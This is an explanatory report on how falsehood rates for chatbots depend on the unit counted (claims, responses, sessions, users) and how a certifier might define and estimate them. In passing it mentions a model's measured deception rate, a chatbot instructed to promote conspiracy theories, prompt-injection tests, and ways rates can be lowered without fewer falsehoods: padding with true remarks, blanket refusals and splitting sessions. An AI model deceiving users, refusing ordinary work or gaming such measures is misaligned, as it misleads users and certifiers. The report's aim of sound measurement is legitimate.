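# Measuring AI falsehoods per conversation and per user for certification

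## What a falsehood rate measures and why the unit of counting matters

A falsehood rate is the share of AI output that is false. Developers use such rates to compare chatbots, and an outside body could use one to certify that a system rarely tells its users false things. To calculate the rate, an evaluator chooses a unit, such as single claims, whole responses, conversations or people, and divides the number of falsehoods, or of units that contain one, by the total number of units. Depending on these choices, rates for the same system in the same week can differ several-fold.

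The unit of counting matters because people usually see many responses, within a conversation and over repeated visits, and their chance of meeting a falsehood grows with use. A response is one reply by the model, and a turn is a user's message together with that reply. A consequential falsehood is a false statement serious enough to count under the certificate's rules. A session is a run of turns that the evaluator treats as one conversation, under a stated rule for where it starts and ends. A session or a person is exposed if the system showed the user at least one consequential falsehood. The window is the period, such as a week, over which the evaluator counts a person's exposure. Reliance means that the user believes or acts on a claim rather than only seeing it.

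### The estimand

An estimand is the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate, and the evaluator fixes it before choosing data or a method. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-3, applies this idea to benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions on which evaluators score language models. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the benchmark's questions only, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those. Evaluators often report one figure, the proportion of correct outputs, without saying which of the two they mean.

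A model's estimated accuracy may be much the same whether it describes only the questions on the test (benchmark accuracy) or the larger population of questions they were sampled from (generalized accuracy), but the uncertainty differs. *New Report*, NIST's overview of the publication, compares models on a set of difficult science questions and shows wider confidence intervals for generalized accuracy, because the test questions are only a sample. Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The same data can therefore show clearly which model did better on this test without establishing which is better at this kind of question. The usual margin of error, based on the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

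Keller and colleagues also fitted generalized linear mixed models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. This type of regression, as used here, estimates a difficulty for each question. It needs more assumptions than simple averaging but gives more precise estimates when those assumptions hold. It also separates variation between questions from a model's inconsistency on a single question. On two tasks from one benchmark, a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on any given question but did much better on some questions than on others. On formal logic problems, they were less consistent on each question, and their scores varied less between questions. Similarly, the same overall falsehood rate can result from errors spread thinly over all users or from errors concentrated on a few, which is called clustering.

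A falsehood certificate needs a generalized estimand, since its readers want to know about the service as people use it and have little interest in the particular transcripts an evaluator graded. The evaluator also has to decide what the rate counts. A question-and-answer benchmark largely hides this decision because each question gets one response and makes one test item. In a conversation, questions, responses and test items may not match one to one, so the evaluator has to say which of them the rate counts.

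### What a certificate would attest

Before ChatGPT was released, *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed certifying AI systems as truthful. Its standards would require systems to make only true statements, whatever they "believe", because a checker can compare a statement with the world without first settling what belief means for a machine. The paper favours judging only what a system said over judging whether a falsehood did damage. Judging damage is expensive because it means tracing events well after the statement, and a standard based on damage could miss people who were harmed indirectly or never noticed the deception.

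Perfect truthfulness is unachievable in practice, so their standard asks systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that an AI system of its time should have recognised were unacceptably likely to be false. They suggested upholding the standard through adjudication bodies, which would evaluate individual statements that someone challenged, and certification bodies, which would assess whether whole systems are robustly truthful.

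A certificate covers a whole system, although the standard applies to individual statements. Evans and colleagues envisaged quantitative measures, with minimum standards that rise over time. Any such minimum needs a denominator, which the definition of a negligent falsehood does not supply. One certifier could require that fewer than one statement in a thousand be a negligent falsehood, and another that fewer than one conversation in a hundred contain any, and both would be applying the definition correctly. Evans and colleagues were partly worried that one system might tell personalised lies to millions of people, but a rate per statement does not measure how many people falsehoods reach. No certification scheme yet states its result per session or per user.

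### Published rates already depend on the unit

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes a system card with each major model, a report on how it tested the model and what it found. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) the company measured falsehoods in two ways on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A second language model with web access picked out the factual claims in each response and looked for errors. The claim-level rate is the percentage of claims with a minor or major error. The response-level rate is the percentage of responses with at least one major error. Human reviewers agreed with the grading model on 75% of the claims, and when OpenAI inspected the disagreements it found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the humans did. The results for two GPT-5 models and two older ones, from a chart that OpenAI published with the card, were these:

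| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

For gpt-5-thinking the two rates are nearly equal, at 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of responses, because counting responses instead of claims raises the rate and counting only major errors lowers it by about as much. The average response makes about 7.5 claims, of which 7.2 are correct. If errors were independent, about 29% of responses would contain at least one (1 − 0.955^7.5 ≈ 0.29). This estimate is calculated from the published averages; OpenAI does not report the figure. The reported 4.8% is far lower because it excludes minor errors, and perhaps also because errors cluster in the same responses. The averages are not enough to separate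 the two causes.

The ranking of models can change too. Per claim, o3 does very slightly better than GPT-4o, but it does somewhat worse per response. Both gaps are small and may be noise, but a certifier with a pass mark of 21% of responses would have passed GPT-4o and failed o3.

The unit also affects how large progress looks. From GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, the claim-level rate fell by 26% and the response-level rate by 44%. More recent models show larger gains at the claim level. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its responses were 18% less likely to contain any error. A month later, in the card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported that the model's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI says this is because GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per response.

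Even the 23% figure is ambiguous. A share of correct claims that starts above about 81% cannot rise by 23% without exceeding 100%. Either GPT-5.4 scored below that on these test cases, which were conversations that users had flagged for errors, or the figure describes a 23% fall in the error rate. If it describes a fall in the error rate, an example with invented numbers shows how both results could be true. Suppose a model goes from 10 claims per response with 5% of them wrong to 12.5 claims with 3.85% wrong, and that errors are independent. Each claim is now 23% less likely to be false, but the share of responses containing an error falls only from about 40% to about 39%.

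A developer could therefore lower a claim-level rate by having the model add safe, true remarks, even though users would still receive just as many falsehoods. OpenAI already corrects for a related effect in its health tests, where longer answers have more chances to satisfy the grading criteria. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company deducts 1.47 points on one such test for every 500 characters beyond 2,000.

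OpenAI published two very different error rates for GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025. *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that 93.9% of the model's ChatGPT answers were free of errors when it could search the web, so about 6% contained errors. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a "hallucination rate" below 1% with browsing in each of five domains, including law and finance. In the original GPT-5 card, that term meant the percentage of claims with an error. The prompts differ, so the unit may not explain the whole gap, but OpenAI notes that claim-level rates are far lower than response-level rates because most responses contain many claims. The update also describes GPT-5.2 Thinking as deceptive "1.6% of the time" in real traffic, a phrase that could refer to responses, conversations or something else.

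In 2026 OpenAI's published hallucination tests moved away from typical use. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the Astra card both use conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI measures whether the new model's response contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged error. OpenAI warns that these cases are especially prone to error and that the results should not be read as production rates. Its October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), again tests for hallucinations on flagged cases. Neither the GPT-5.6 card nor the Astra card includes a rate per session or per user among its hallucination results. Both are less useful to a certifier than the 2025 card, which at least drew on representative prompts.

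OpenAI does forecast how often some other behaviours will occur in ordinary use, counting them by turn. For example, it estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. Its mental health tests use longer conversations, in which a simulated user talks with the model and a grader checks every reply. The result is still the share of messages that comply with policy. One bad reply among twenty counts as 5% non-compliance, and the result doesn't show how many conversations contained a bad reply.

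Security testers instead count whether any attack in a series succeeds. The Astra card includes tests by the company Gray Swan of attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds is 8.5%. Similarly, a session counts as exposed if at least one response fails.

### An example service

An invented service will serve as the running example. In one week it has 1,000 users, who fall into three groups.

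| Group | Users | Sessions per user | Responses per session | All sessions | All responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 800 | 1 | 2 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Regular | 150 | 5 | 4 | 750 | 3,000 |
| Heavy | 50 | 20 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | 2,550 | 14,600 |

We assume that each response has a 1% chance of containing a consequential falsehood, independently of the others. Real errors may not follow this pattern, but the assumption keeps the arithmetic simple. The service's falsehood rate is then 1% if we count responses, 5.5% if we count sessions and 8.7% if we count users.

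All three figures are correct. The second and third are higher because a session or a person counts as exposed after only one false response, and most have several chances of getting one. The unit also determines which users dominate the result. Heavy users are 5% of people but account for 39% of sessions and 68% of responses. A rate per response therefore mainly reflects their experience, while a rate per user gives 80% of its weight to people who had a single session with two responses.

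A reader also can't work out one rate from another without knowing how the falsehoods are distributed. At 1% of responses, the service produces about 146 false ones in the week. A single heavy user, who receives 200 responses, could receive all of them, in which case 0.1% of users would be exposed. If each went to a different user, 14.6% would be exposed. A reader whose certificate gave only the 1% rate couldn't distinguish between these cases.

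## Defining a session and deciding when it counts as exposed

The running example gave a rate of 5.5% per session, with the boundaries of each session already set. In real logs, an evaluator has to draw those boundaries, choose what to record about each session, and decide how to treat sessions in which, for example, the model retracted a false statement.

### Where a session begins and ends

The simplest choice is to define a session as a chat thread, the messages that a service stores together and lists as one conversation. Services already record threads, so the evaluator does not have to judge where one stops, and the model normally receives the thread's earlier messages as input when it replies. But a thread has no definite end, because a user can reopen it weeks later and ask another question. A session that the evaluator recorded as unexposed may then become exposed. If the service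 has replaced its model in the meantime, the session will also mix replies from two systems, and the certificate covers only one of them.

Web analytics instead ends a session after a period without activity. Google's *[GA4] Session*, a help page for its analytics product, lists a default of 30 minutes, which a site's operator can change, and a maximum of 7 hours and 55 minutes. Halfaker, Uduwage, Warncke-Wang and colleagues (2014) found strong regularities in the timing of people's actions across video games, searches, page views and volunteer work, so they disagreed with some researchers' view that any such threshold is arbitrary. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *The New Shape of Search*, applied the 30-minute rule to people's use of AI assistants and treated each session only as a proxy for a single task.

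Iannelli and Ai could also see their panel's searches and web visits, and they counted these as activity that kept a session open. Someone who left the assistant, browsed for 40 minutes and came back was still in the same session. An evaluator who has only the assistant's own logs would see a 40-minute gap and start a new session.

Whether sessions are defined by thread or by time gap affects the count more than the exact length of the gap does. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) counted ChatGPT use in the browsing records of US households both ways. Counting each thread once per household per month gave 263,008 conversations. Starting a new session whenever more than an hour passed before the household loaded the same thread again gave 409,133 sessions, 56% more. Shortening the gap to 30 minutes added 4.9% to that figure, and lengthening it to two hours removed 4.4%. These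 counts are based on page loads, so they include sessions in which a person only reread an old answer. A certificate should require each session to contain at least one new response, because sessions without any output would dilute the rate.

An evaluator who has timestamps can easily repeat the calculation with other gaps. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), a field experiment on a chatbot platform, used a 30-minute gap and then tried 60 and 90 minutes. The chatbot's more personal style raised the number of sessions by 7.3% under the 60-minute rule and 7.1% under the 90-minute rule. The choice of gap doesn't affect measures that need no session boundary, such as the total number of exchanges. A falsehood rate could be more sensitive to the gap than the session results were, because a longer gap makes sessions longer.

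A session could also be everything a person does with the assistant to complete one task. This fits how falsehoods cause trouble, since a wrong answer about visa rules on Monday can spoil a booking on Wednesday. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026), a study of a travel platform's assistant, joined visits into one "journey" unless 48 hours passed without activity. One version also started a new journey between two visits that were more than eight hours apart and both contained orders.

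Time alone is a poor way to separate sessions when several tasks run at once. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) studied search requests from AI agents, which can send many queries in parallel. It assigned each query to the session whose meaning it best continued and allowed at most 10 minutes between consecutive queries. A rule like this needs a classifier to decide what belongs together, and the classifier's mistakes affect the falsehood rate. Whoever builds the classifier also has a good deal of discretion.

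For a certificate, the best rule is probably to end a session once a user has been inactive across all threads for 30 minutes. The developer designs the interface and can make it open a new thread at any time, but has less control over when a person stops typing. The rule also suits assistants with memory across threads, which can carry a falsehood from one thread into the next. However, it merges unrelated questions asked within the same half hour, and it requires the service to recognise a user across threads, which is often impossible for people who are not logged in. The clock should stop while the model is working, because an agent may take hours to reply and the user hasn't left.

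Under any of these rules, the judge (the person or model that labels the responses) needs to see relevant material from before the session started. For example, the truth of "Yes, keep taking that dose" depends on the dose, which may appear only in last month's messages. If the reply is false, it counts as a falsehood in the session in which the model gave it.

### Three ways to summarise a session

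Suppose session *s* contains responses 1 to *T*. Let *A* be the set of distinct consequential falsehoods in those responses. Let *R* be the subset of *A* that the model withdrew, either by retracting the statement or by accepting the user's correction, and did not repeat afterwards. The evaluator can record any of three numbers for the session.

| Summary | Definition | Average over all sessions |
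|---|---|---|
| Exposure | *E* = 1 if *A* contains anything, otherwise 0 | Session exposure rate |
| Distinct falsehoods | *D* = the number of items in *A* | Mean number of falsehoods per session |
| Standing falsehood | *L* = 1 if *A* contains anything that is not in *R*, otherwise 0 | Share of sessions that end with a falsehood uncorrected |

*L* can never exceed *E*, and *E* can never exceed *D*, so the three averages always come in that order.

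Suppose a user asks about a tax return and gets five responses. The first gives a wrong filing deadline, and the second and fourth repeat it. The third gives a wrong penalty for late filing, which the model retracts in the fifth. Four of the five responses contain a falsehood, but there are only two different falsehoods, so *D* is 2. *E* is 1, and *L* is also 1 because nobody corrects the deadline.

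The evaluator needs a rule for when two statements count as the same falsehood. A workable rule is to count them once if a single correction would fix both. "The deadline is 15 May" and "so you still have until the middle of May" count once, since a user who learns the true date can discard both. Repetition may well make a person more likely to believe the claim, and an evaluator who wants to capture that can also report the number of false responses. If the model gives the same wrong date in a new session, that session also counts as exposed.

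Matching statements across turns adds work for the judge and another source of error. *E* doesn't require matching, because a single falsehood is enough for a session to count as exposed. Exposure is therefore the more reliable headline figure, but a session with one falsehood counts the same as a session with twenty.

*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives two scores to the last response in Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns. The strict score requires a response to meet every requirement, while the weighted score gives partial credit. The paper ranks models by the weighted score and uses the strict one to judge whether a response is usable as it stands, since a single wrong amount may require a person to fix it. The best model, GPT-5.5, met every requirement in only 41.1% of its responses. A certificate could likewise lead with *E* and print *D* beside it.

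In the running example, each response independently has a 1% chance of containing a falsehood, so a session of *T* responses is exposed with probability 1 − 0.99^*T*.

| Responses in session | Sessions | Chance of exposure | Expected exposed sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | 2.0% | 15.9 |
| 4 | 750 | 3.9% | 29.6 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 9.6% | 95.6 |
| Total | 2,550 | 5.5% | 141.1 |

If each false response adds one new falsehood, the mean of *D* is 146 / 2,550, or 5.7 falsehoods per 100 sessions. This is only slightly above the exposure rate, because few sessions contain more than one falsehood when errors are rare and independent.

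Suppose that 40% of falsehoods are retracted before the session ends, again independently. Each response then has a 0.6% chance of leaving a standing falsehood. Among sessions of 10 responses, 1 − 0.994^10, or 5.8%, have a standing falsehood, compared with 9.6% that are exposed. Among all sessions, 3.4% have a standing falsehood and 5.5% are exposed. A certificate that said only "falsehoods per session" could be referring to either measure.

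### Retractions, corrections, early exits and refusals

Drug trials have a similar difficulty. Researchers may plan to measure patients' pain after eight weeks, but some patients stop taking the drug, some add another painkiller and some die. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which develops common guidelines for drug regulators and companies, calls these intercurrent events. They happen after treatment starts and affect what a measurement means or whether it exists. In its guideline E9(R1), adopted in 2019, the council asks researchers to decide in advance how the estimand will account for each kind of event. The US edition, the FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), describes five strategies for doing this.

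*Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) adapted the guideline's general framework to tests of AI systems. Applying the five strategies to falsehoods in conversations, as in the right-hand column below, is a new proposal.

| Strategy | In a drug trial | In a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the measurement whether or not the event happened | Count a session as exposed even if the model later retracted the falsehood |
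| Hypothetical | Estimate what the measurement would have been in a stated scenario without the event | Estimate whether the session would have been exposed if the user had stayed longer |
| Composite variable | Make the event part of the outcome, for example by counting patients who stop because of side effects as failures | Count a session only if it contained a falsehood and nobody corrected it |
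| While on treatment | Use only what happened before the event | Count the falsehoods that the user saw before leaving |
| Principal stratum | Study only the patients who would, or would not, have the event under a given treatment | Compare two models only on requests that both would answer |

The analogy is loose because the guideline is about comparing a treatment with an alternative, while a certificate describes one system. *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026) criticizes the guideline for having researchers consider intercurrent events before they specify the treatment strategies and outcomes, and argues that this order has caused misunderstanding. A certifier can avoid the problem by fixing the session boundary and the summary first.

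A session should still count as exposed when the model retracts a falsehood, because the user may already have acted on the statement or may never read the retraction. But if the exposure rate were the only one published, a developer would gain nothing by making its model better at correcting itself, so the standing-falsehood rate should be published too.

The value of a retraction depends on whether it changes what the user believes. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had Americans talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They instructed the chatbot to argue to some participants that the theory was true. In the first study, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, this raised average belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told these participants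 that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points lower than before the experiment. With the standard GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 15.4 after the correction, again ending below its starting level. Corrections also reversed the effect in a later study with four newer models.

These results show that people can abandon a false belief that a chatbot has just given them. They are weaker evidence about ordinary retractions, because the participants got an explicit warning and a whole conversation devoted to the correction, whereas a chatbot correcting its own mistake may offer one sentence in the middle of a long reply. The researchers also measured belief straight after the correction, so the results don't show how long the effect lasts.

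Unprompted retractions may also be rare. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) tested three small models on two sets of questions. The models retracted 1.5% to 26% of their wrong answers, although their replies to separate verification questions indicated that they knew enough to recognise the errors. The 40% in the example above is high by comparison, but current large models may do better.

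User corrections are a further problem because they depend on what the user already knows. *Not One Belief* (2026) examined 81 trivia items that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, got wrong and still got wrong on a second turn. Asking again, up to the tenth turn, fixed three, and starting a fresh chat fixed none. Supplying the right answer fixed between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording, but a user who can do that is in little danger of being misled. The standing-falsehood rate will therefore tend to be lowest among users who know the subject. Evaluators can account for this by separately reporting how many retractions the model made without prompting. If the user objects and the model insists, the falsehood stands. If the model accepts a wrong correction, it has produced a new falsehood.

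When users leave early, the natural choice is to count only the responses they saw. For an estimand of this kind, the FDA recommends also reporting when the event happened, which here means the distribution of session lengths. A hypothetical rate, such as the share of sessions that would be exposed if everyone stayed for 10 responses, could help compare services whose users have different habits. But it rests on assumptions about turns that never took place, and these are hard to defend if falsehoods themselves drive people away.

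Leaving early is different from missing data. The guideline does not treat a patient's withdrawal from the study as an intercurrent event in itself, because the outcome still exists and the researchers only failed to observe it. The chatbot equivalent is a conversation that the user deleted or the service did not keep. Its falsehoods still reached someone, so the evaluator has to account for the missing conversation when estimating the rate, without changing the definition.

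Refusals lower the rate because a reply that makes no claims can't contain a false one. If a model refuses half of all requests at random, a session of 10 responses contains five real answers on average, and its chance of exposure falls from 9.6% to 4.9%. Refusing everything would bring the rate to zero. Sessions with refusals should stay in the denominator because they are part of how people experience the service, but the certificate should also state the refusal rate. The same trivia experiment suggests that refusals can remove many correct answers too. When the prompt invited the model to abstain if it was not confident, it abstained on 94% of the questions it had persistently got wrong and 62% of those it had got right.

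Comparing two models using only the sessions in which each one answered can mislead, because a model that refuses the hardest questions is judged only on easier ones. The principal stratum strategy instead compares both models on the requests that neither would refuse. In a test, unlike in a drug trial, the evaluator can often find these requests by sending every request to both models.

### Splitting sessions to lower the rate

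A developer can lower a session exposure rate without removing any falsehoods by splitting sessions into shorter ones. Splitting a session of 10 responses into two of five reduces the chance that a session is exposed from 9.6% to 4.9%. The user still reads the same 10 responses, which contain 0.1 falsehoods on average, but the evaluator now divides by twice as many sessions.

Suppose the developer in the example service splits only the 1,000 longest sessions in two. The number of sessions rises from 2,550 to 3,550. The expected number of exposed sessions rises only from 141 to 143, because a few of the original sessions had falsehoods in both halves, so the session exposure rate falls from 5.5% to 4.0%.

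A service might split conversations in good faith, by opening a new thread after a fixed number of messages to save computing costs or by suggesting a fresh chat whenever the topic changes. Under a thread rule, either change would make the service look more truthful and would lower the mean number of distinct falsehoods per session. Splitting can also make a particular falsehood count as standing when it otherwise would not, because a retraction that used to come before the end of the session may now come after it.

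The certifier should therefore fix the session rule before seeing the results and apply it to the raw timestamps, regardless of how the service defines a session. Repeating the calculation with gaps of 15 and 60 minutes would show how much the result depends on the rule. The certificate should also give a rate per user over a fixed window. Splitting sessions doesn't change which responses a person receives in the week, so the example's user exposure rate stays at 8.7%.

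Splitting conversations into shorter sessions can noticeably lower the share that count as exposed. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) introduced AuthenHallu, a set of 400 dialogues from real users with exactly two query-response pairs each. Annotators found hallucinations in 163 of the 400 dialogues and 251 of the 800 pairs, so counting each pair as its own session would lower the session rate from 40.8% to 31.4% on the same text and labels.

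The published totals also imply that, of the 163 dialogues containing the 251 affected pairs, 88 had a hallucination in both pairs and 75 in only one. If errors had been independent, about 53% of dialogues would have contained at least one. The actual share is well below that because the errors were clustered.

AuthenHallu's hallucination rates are a poor guide to current services. The dialogues date from April to August 2023, come from 25 models, and exclude story writing, coding and languages other than English. The researchers also chose the dialogues closest to the centre of each topic cluster instead of drawing them at random. Their definition of a hallucination is broader than a falsehood. Of the 251 affected responses, 85 conflicted with the user's request and nine contradicted the context, leaving 157 that conflicted with facts, or 19.6% of pairs. The published totals don't give the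 share of dialogues containing a factual conflict, but anyone could compute it from the public labels.

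## Working out how falsehoods accumulate over a conversation

To convert a falsehood rate per response into a rate per session, an evaluator needs to know at which turn falsehoods first appear and how strongly they cluster in the same sessions. They did cluster in the AuthenHallu dialogues.

### From responses to sessions

In the running example, every response has the same chance of containing a consequential falsehood, regardless of what came before. If that chance is *p*, all *n* responses in a session are free of falsehoods with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the session is exposed with probability

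1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At *p* = 1%, the share exposed to at least one falsehood grows from 9.6% after 10 responses to 39.5% after 50 and 63.4% after 100.

In real conversations the chance may change from turn to turn, and one error may lead to another. A more general formula allows for both. It uses the first-falsehood hazard, *h*ₜ, which is the probability that turn *t* brings the session's first consequential falsehood if none came before. The term "hazard" comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event such as a death or a machine failure to happen. A session is still clean after *k* turns only if it got through each of them without a falsehood, so the exposed share after *k* turns is

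1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₖ)

This formula holds however the errors depend on one another, because each hazard is conditional on the earlier turns. If all the hazards equal *p*, it reduces to the simpler formula.

The hazard describes only sessions that have been clean so far. Falsehoods after a session's first don't change the exposed share, because the session already counts. Suppose the hazard is 1% at every turn, but after a session's first falsehood, each later response has a 10% chance of containing another because the model builds on its mistake. A 10-turn session still has a 9.6% chance of being exposed, but the expected number of false responses rises from 0.10 to 0.14. At turn *t*, a fraction 0.99^(*t* − 1) of sessions is still clean and has a 1% chance of a false response, while the rest have a 10% chance. The sum over 10 turns is 0.139.

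An evaluator who knew only the totals would see that 1.39% of responses were false. Putting that figure into the simple formula gives an exposed share of 13.1%, which is too high by more than a third.

The rate at each turn can mislead too. In the same example, the share of false responses climbs from 1.0% at turn 1 to 1.8% at turn 10, although a clean session's risk of a first falsehood never changes. *MM-Snowball* (2026), a study of conversations about images, defines "hallucination snowballing" as growth in the expected size of error from one turn to the next. The example meets that definition if each falsehood has a size of 1, so snowballing can occur without exposing any additional sessions to falsehoods.

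This also affects how much an evaluator has to label. To estimate the exposed share, the judge can stop reading each session at its first consequential falsehood, but has to read the whole session to count distinct or standing falsehoods.

### How clustering lowers the exposed share

Falsehoods can also cluster without causing one another, because some sessions are riskier from the start. Perhaps the user is asking about obscure court cases instead of capital cities. A common way to represent this is the beta-binomial model, which draws each session's error chance from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) and then treats the responses within the session as independent. The model's two parameters are the mean error rate *m* and the within-session correlation *ρ*, which ranges from 0, where every session carries the same risk, to 1, where either all or none of the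 responses in a session contain falsehoods.

With a mean of 1% and a correlation of 0.2, the exposed share of 10-response sessions is 5.3%, not 9.6%. The model gives a hazard of

*h*ₜ = *m*(1 − *ρ*) / (1 − *ρ* + *ρ*(*t* − 1))

which falls from 1.0% at turn 1 to 0.3% at turn 10. No individual session becomes safer as it goes on. The risky sessions tend to have their first falsehood early, so those that are still clean at turn 10 are mostly the safe ones.

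The table compares the three patterns over 10 responses.

| Pattern | False responses | Expected number per session | Sessions exposed | Share that the simple formula would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1.00% | 0.10 | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Errors lead to more errors | 1.39% | 0.14 | 9.6% | 13.1% |
| Some sessions are riskier | 1.00% | 0.10 | 5.3% | 9.6% |

When sessions of equal length differ only in their risk, the simple formula never underestimates the chance of exposure. Doubling the risk per response in a session less than doubles its chance of exposure, because some of the extra falsehoods fall in sessions that already had one. In the third row, the average exposed session contains 1.9 false responses, compared with about 1.05 when errors are independent.

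The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration. The AuthenHallu totals imply a correlation of about 0.56 between the two responses in a dialogue, which is probably too high for a single service. The dataset mixes output from 25 models of varying quality, which makes errors cluster even if each model's errors are independent. Some of the correlation may also come from mistakes in the first response that caused mistakes in the second.

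Errors may cluster in a conversation because one leads to another or because the subject is difficult. It is hard to tell which from ordinary logs. An experimenter can replace a false response with a correct one and see whether the model makes fewer errors in the next turn. If it does, the earlier error was contributing to the later ones. If it makes just as many, the difficulty of the subject was probably the cause.

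### Experiments on later turns

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Outside coding, the models must cite sources, and an automated judge checks whether each source exists and supports the claim. In coding, the judge looks for invented packages and functions. The researchers tested 17 configurations of models released between August and December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average hallucination rate, 30.2%, on these deliberately hard questions.

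Hallucination rates rose from turn to turn in conversations about legal cases, research and medicine, but fell in those about coding. Fan and colleagues say they fell because coding conversations start with a broad request and narrow to fixing a particular function, which leaves less room for invention. They attribute the rise elsewhere to models building on their own mistakes. In the research conversations, models did repeat between 3.7% (DeepSeek-Reasoner) and 20.5% (GPT-5.2) of their incorrect first-turn references in later turns.

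Most of the incorrect references therefore did not recur, although a mistake could influence later answers without being repeated word for word. Follow-up questions may also ask for more obscure details. In either case, a rising rate per turn doesn't show that the hazard rose, because the hazard measures risk only in conversations without an earlier error.

Fan and colleagues average their hallucination rates over the three turns and don't report the share of conversations with at least one hallucination. Their coding results give a range for that share, because in coding they judged whole responses. GPT-5.2-thinking with web search hallucinated in 15.8% of coding responses. The share of conversations affected would be 15.8% if the same conversations failed at every turn, 47.4% if no conversation failed more than once, and about 40% if errors were independent across turns.

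In *KnowMT-Bench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared answers to the same question with and without a conversation leading up to it. They wrote 801 sequences of two to five questions on medicine, finance and law. The models, released between mid-2024 and mid-2025, answered every question, but the researchers scored only the last answer. Llama-3.3-70B's factual score, which combines accuracy and completeness, fell from 24.0 when it answered the final question alone to 21.2 at the end of a conversation. Its hallucination score rose from 3.5 to 4.3. Other models generally did worse in conversation too, but the loss didn't grow steadily with the number of turns.

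Chen and colleagues then replaced weaker models' conversation history with one written by GPT-4o, and the weaker models' final answers improved. This suggests that the quality of the earlier answers matters more than the length of the conversation. Looking up documents at each turn also helped. With retrieval, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 43.2 in conversation, slightly above its 42.9 on the single question. A service with web search may therefore accumulate errors quite differently from the same model without it.

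*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether errors cause later errors. The researchers gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. Each turn named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, some of them wrong, and measured how often it made the correct update at turn 100. An update counted as correct if the model added the right number, even if the running total was already wrong.

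With an error-free history, any loss of accuracy must come from the length of the conversation, which corresponds to a rising first-falsehood hazard. The smaller models, from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families of spring 2025, lost accuracy. Much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) and Kimi K2 (July 2025), stayed nearly perfect. But they too did worse as the share of wrong answers in their history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Such models would have a nearly flat hazard, then a higher error rate after their first mistake, as in the 1% and 10% example.

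By contrast, the Qwen3 thinking models, which are trained to reason at length before answering, were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. This may be because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors, but dropping older turns from their context reduced it. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites research in which leaving out all of a model's own earlier replies sometimes did no harm to the conversation. A service that did this might pass on fewer errors, but its model couldn't retract a statement that was no longer in its context.

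Thinking doesn't always protect a model, however. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models released between January and November 2025 on eight kinds of task in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. They put one or two wrong solutions in the prompt, told the model to check them, and asked for a new solution. Performance typically fell by 10–20%, and the new solutions to one arithmetic puzzle resembled the wrong ones in structure. Telling the model that a solution was wrong did not generally restore its accuracy.

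The strongest models' scores dropped much less. With one wrong draft, GPT-5 (August 2025) went from 91.1% to 84.8% on one set of competition problems, but only from 88.8% to 88.1% on another. Gemini 3 Pro's (November 2025) scores did not drop on either set. The researchers tested these models only on competition mathematics, using problems that other models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, so the drops may be larger or smaller on everyday questions.

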